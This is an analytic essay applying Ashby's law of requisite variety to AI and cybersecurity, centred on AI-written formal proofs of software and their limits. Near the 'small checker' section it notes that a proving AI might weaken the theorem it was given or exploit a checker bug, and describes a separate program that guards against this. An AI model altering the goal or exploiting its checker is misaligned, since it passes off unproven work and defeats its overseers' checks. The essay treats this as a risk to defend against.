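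The law most constrains the side that has to succeed every time. A thief who wants one copy of some records has to succeed only once, so the defender has to stop every attempt. But a spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for a year has to stay hidden every day, while the defender has to notice only once.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collects nine arguments that the advantage lies with defenders and nine that it lies with attackers, and considers how AI might affect each. These bear most directly on the law:

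| Asymmetry | Favours | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| One success can be enough | Attackers | More attempts in the same time, so each has to fail more often |
| Attackers choose the target, time and goal | Attackers | Quicker use of brief opportunities, but perhaps fewer easy targets |
| Defenders have to keep systems running | Attackers | Better checks that a patch won't break anything |
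| Many systems share the same flaw | Attackers | One model's coding habits could spread a flaw widely |
| Attackers have to pass every defence | Defenders | Depends on whether intrusion or detection speeds up more |
| Defenders can watch their own networks | Defenders | Far more data examined, though attackers can deceive the AI |
| Attack takes time | Defenders | Shorter attacks give less warning |
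| Defenders are more numerous and share what they learn | Defenders | Faster sharing, but also more attackers |
| Defenders can install as much computing power as they can afford | Defenders | Intruders may have to make do with smaller models |

The survey doesn't try to add these up, and concludes that the subject is too varied for a single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence.

Several of the defenders' advantages partly restore the conditions of Ashby's game. Monitoring lets R see more of D's moves, and defenders can record almost anything on their own machines without hiding it. When defenders share information about attacks, one that is new to the first company it hits can be a row in every other company's table by the next day, so an attacker who wants to reuse a discovery has to hurry or use it sparingly.

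The attackers' advantages matter more to some defenders than to others. Criminals who want a ransom from any hospital will look for the one with the weakest defences, so a hospital can gain some safety by being harder to attack than its neighbours. This does not make the country as a whole safer, or a hospital that someone has singled out.

The last row of the table is also relevant to whether a defender needs AI as general as the attacker's. To use a model inside a network, an intruder has to run it on the victim's machines, where defenders might notice a large one, or send data to a model elsewhere, which defenders may notice and block. A firewall that allows outgoing connections only to approved addresses could keep an attacker from using most of a general AI's abilities during the break-in. It would not affect the attacker's preparation, which can include studying public software with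 the largest model available.

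## Using general AI to build simple defences

Defenders can also prepare with the largest model available. A company that doesn't trust a general AI to run its live mail server could use one months earlier to write the server's software or prove properties of it. Rohlf (2025), in *The definition of cyber "defense"*, complains that policy debates often count as defenders only the people who watch for incidents and respond to them. He also counts the engineers who design and write software, and he expects AI to help defence significantly more than offence. On this view, a hospital might do without general AI as long as its suppliers have it. But if whoever builds a simple defence has to supply in advance all the variety it lacks at run time, this may only move the requirement earlier.

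### Three rules for 400 disturbances

Ashby's water bath shows that a builder can supply much less variety than the finished regulator has. Suppose that one of three things happens to the bath each minute: a draught cools it, sunshine warms it, or somebody puts a cold object in. A run of 400 such disturbances can take 3⁴⁰⁰ forms, a variety of 634 bits. If each disturbance needs its own response, the regulator must be able to produce as many sequences of responses. Ashby points out that a machine can do this with three rules: answer a draught with α, sunshine with β and a cold object with γ. The machine's description fits on one line, but it has 634 bits of variety over the whole run because the disturbances drive it through the sequence.

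### Choosing the machine

Somebody has to choose those three rules. With three possible responses to each of three disturbances, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible machines, so picking the right one takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Ashby treats all design this way, as a selection from a set of possibilities and therefore as a message from the maker to the thing made. To make the quantities easier to see, he suggests imagining that the designer gives all the instructions by telephone. Dictating the three rules would take about 4.75 bits, compared with about 634 for all 400 responses.

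The same reasoning applies to a fixed barrier. Suppose engineers could build a mail server in 1,024 ways, and 4 of these would block all 4,096 kinds of attack. Choosing one of the 4 takes at least log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits of selection, and the engineers do it once. A defender without a barrier who needed a separate response to each kind of attack would have to gather 12 bits every time. Designing a barrier can therefore take less selection than responding to a single attack without one. The amount depends on how rare good designs are among the available ones, and the number of kinds of attack affects it only by making good designs rarer.

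These figures need careful handling because they measure a choice from a given set, not the thing chosen. One of Ashby's exercises, on how much design goes into a penny stamp, has two correct answers, depending on the set. If the stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each at one of 10 intensities, the answer is nearly 50,000 bits. If the Queen picks it from three finished drawings, the answer is 1.6 bits.

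The number of bits also doesn't measure the work of finding a good design. The engineers need only 8 bits, but to find out which designs are good they might have to test 1,024 designs against 4,096 attacks, more than four million tests. Ashby's law puts no limit on how hard that search is or how capable the searcher has to be, so the claim that the builder must be a general AI needs a separate argument.

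### Small regulators that build larger ones

In his last chapter, Ashby asks whether a regulator can produce another regulator with more capacity than its own. He writes that the law "absolutely prohibits any direct and simple magnification", just as the conservation of energy does for power. But the law allows a regulator to draw on other sources. A crane driver can lift a locomotive by moving a handle because coal or oil supplies the power.

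Suppose the owner of a water bath has to correct its temperature 100 times a day. Each correction is a choice between heating and cooling, which takes one bit, so a year of corrections takes 36,500 bits. If the owner can make a thermostat using 1,000 bits, the gain over a year is about 36-fold. In another of Ashby's examples, twenty men can't adjust the temperature and humidity of 2,000 rooms by hand, but they may be able to maintain 2,000 air-conditioners. The extra information comes partly from whoever designed the machines and partly from the rooms, since each air-conditioner measures its own room directly.

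The builder and the user can also be different people. Ashby imagines someone whose apparatus suffers hundreds of voltage fluctuations a second, too many to correct by hand. He solves the problem by choosing a mains stabiliser from a catalogue that also offers a television set and a frequency changer. Ashby admits that the buyer is blatantly dependent on the manufacturer's skill. A hospital that buys a verified operating system also depends on its maker's skill. The hospital doesn't need that skill itself, but it does need some way to choose the right product.

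### Twenty person-years and 123 libraries

Until recently, very few organisations had the resources to build barriers with formal proofs of correctness. Verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned some of these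 tests into theorems, which cover 239 test programs and all inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each theorem states that its test program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

The gain over testing is enormous. Inputs of up to 64 megabytes have a variety of about 512 million bits. A fuzzer that tried a million different inputs a second for ten years would try only about 2⁴⁸ of them, which is a variety of 48 bits.

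The guarantees are much weaker than seL4's, however. The seL4 proofs show that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas a photo library that turned every picture grey could satisfy the new theorems. The new theorems also don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never reach, and they describe single-threaded programs on a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a relatively simple family of processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different version of the standard C library.

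Leip's project shows how much that difference matters. On RISC-V, the simpler C library compares two pieces of text with 14 instructions. The routine his team had to analyse for x86, the processor type in ordinary PCs and servers, has 316 instructions, with 45 jumps between them. The team published what it believes is the first proof about a complete run of such a program, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the program runs on the exact processor in the team's development machine.

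A fairer comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified it with AI agents in 102 days, including building the framework for the proofs. Two people working full time for 102 days would be a little over half a person-year. AI doesn't account for the whole difference, because they could start from existing work, such as a formal model of RISC-V processors.

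Their guarantee is stronger than seL4's in some respects and weaker in others. It covers eight processor cores running at once, and sudden power failures. But it only rules out wrong actions, so a system that stopped and did nothing would also satisfy it. It also doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor model.

The project is a good example of Ashby's amplification. The two researchers' prompts were about three times as long as their paper, but the finished proof has 1.6 million lines. Most of the difference came from what the model had already learned and from a program that rejected its mistakes.

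### Why a small checker is enough

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may try dozens of divisions before arriving at 83 × 97. Anyone can then check the answer with one multiplication, no matter who or what found it. A formal proof is a long chain of steps, each about as easy to check because it must follow from earlier ones by a rule from a fixed list. The checker only has to apply those rules, without understanding the proof's overall strategy.

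Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses for language models because if a model hallucinates nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Ashby describes the same arrangement as selection by veto, in which one part of a machine keeps changing while another rejects every state until a suitable one appears. He thought any machine built to amplify selection would have to work this way.

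The checker is a fixed barrier. It gives the same safe outcome, "rejected", for every invalid proof, so a more inventive prover doesn't require a more inventive checker. Using general AI for defence also introduces a new source of disturbances, but a hospital can reduce this problem by installing the finished program and keeping the AI out of its network. Nobody has to trust the prover as long as the checker is sound and the theorem is the right one.

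Neither condition holds automatically. An AI that can't prove a theorem might change it into an easier one. Axiom uses agents built on frontier models to verify cryptographic circuits, and a separate program checks that the agents haven't altered the theorem. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people now also ask whether an AI might have exploited a bug in the checker.

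People still spend a lot of time choosing the theorem. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the main human bottleneck was the definitions and theorem statements that somebody has to read and compare with the original paper. Claude's versions worked but read poorly, and the team spent most of its time revising them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also find that across the field, as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specifying what the software should do and modelling the world it runs in.

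A mistake there can undo the whole effort. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), a hostile account of another firm's work, describes a formally verified cryptographic library that gave wrong outputs because of a bug in a layer beneath it. Keles points out that earlier landmarks such as seL4 earned their reputation through years of peer review, and still had bugs. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than anyone can review that thoroughly. He wants people to stop using the phrase and instead say which properties of which program they have verified. A hospital choosing from a catalogue would need that information too.

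### Does the builder have to be general?

Natural selection built the tortoise's shell without any intelligence. Ashby says that a regulator can arise in only two ways: it survives natural selection, or another regulator makes it. In principle, therefore, a builder doesn't have to be general if it has millions of years and failures along the way are acceptable.

A builder with little time needs a fast way to search, and Ashby shows how much the method matters. He puts the number of atoms in the visible universe at about 10⁷³. Finding a particular one by checking a million atoms a second would be hopeless, but if the searcher could ask each second which half of the remaining atoms contains it, the search would take just over four minutes. A similar method works for machines made of independent parts. A machine with 50 switches of 25 positions each has about 10⁷⁰ settings, but a builder who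 can judge each switch separately needs at most 1,250 trials.

Proofs often divide this way, because the checker can judge each intermediate result separately. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's framework lets a prover work on one function, processor core or device at a time. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof with 29,500 intermediate theorems, which Claude wrote largely on its own in 11 days. A narrow prover might handle many of these pieces. Deciding how to divide the problem is harder, and for software it also requires understanding what the program is for.

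In practice, general models now do much of this work. When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that it was surprisingly good at theorem proving, although it wasn't a specialised prover. It still needed an expert as its "project manager". Kaashoek and Zeldovich likewise planned the proof of xv6 in considerable detail. In both cases a general AI worked with a human, who also has general intelligence, so these results don't show that something narrower could have replaced either one, or that the AI could have managed alone.

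General and specialised provers are hard to compare cleanly because companies now build specialised provers out of general models. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) presents AlphaProof Code, Google DeepMind's system for proofs about software. It uses the general model Gemini, and its agents wrote over three million lines of proof about the core encryption of the messaging app Signal, down to the processor's instructions. The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). Axiom's prover also consists of general models with specialised tools around them.

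Bug-finding offers a more direct comparison. Fuzzers are narrow tools, and OSS-Fuzz runs them on libraries like the 123 that Claude worked on. While trying to prove that those libraries couldn't crash, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. A failed proof identifies the exact input that causes the crash, however rare, while a fuzzer has to hit it by chance. So Claude's results are partly due to the method, not the model's generality.

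Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* presents proof as a complement to general models. Its main theorem is about a blockchain, and states that any transaction the network accepts will be able to pay its fees. This is not obvious, because an exception in the rules lets some accounts spend from their reserves. The proof about the blockchain model took 4 person-weeks in July 2025, when AI agents could help much less than they can now. General models may have caught up since, but the case suggests that defenders can use a narrow, exact method to find bugs that a general model misses when reading code.

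### Building that never ends

A proof about compiled code applies to one version of one program. If a developer changes a line, or a newer compiler translates it differently, somebody has to repair the proof. Other defences also need updating as attackers change their tactics and viruses mutate. A defender who uses general AI to build simple defences might therefore need it permanently, in which case they would have gained little by keeping it out of the live system.

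Ashby's bath suggests how much rebuilding this involves. The three rules work only because the same three disturbances recur. If a fourth appears, such as a leak, the number of possible sequences of 400 disturbances rises from 3⁴⁰⁰ to 4⁴⁰⁰ (from 634 bits to 800), but the machine needs only one more rule. Similarly, the work of building barriers grows with the number of classes of attack, while the work of patching grows with the number of flaws.

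Patching shows why the difference matters. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. By 22 May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 91% of those, and the projects had adopted 97 fixes. Like Ashby's general with his slow dictation, the defenders had far more information to pass on than their channel could carry, and a more capable bug-finder would only have added to the backlog. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* concludes that security should depend on proving that vulnerabilities are absent, rather than on racing to fix the next one.

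That reply works best for classes such as memory errors, where thousands of flaws share a cause. It works less well for mistakes specific to one program, because each may need its own theorem, or for influenza vaccines, which, unlike air filters, have to be revised regularly.

Defenders also have more control over the pace of building than over the pace of attacks, because a server's owner decides when to change its software and can hold back a new version until its proof is ready. This advantage disappears when the owner has to change something immediately, for example because an assumption behind the proof has turned out to be false. In the bath example, the machine can easily be extended to handle a fourth disturbance, such as a leak, once somebody knows about it, but somebody has to notice the first leak and the bath has to survive it.

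*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, as the lower-risk choice, and having definite plans for getting people to adopt the verified versions. Alongside verification, it recommends other measures that can cover larger programs and deliver results sooner. Adoption may well be the slowest step, since a hospital gains nothing from verified software until it installs it.
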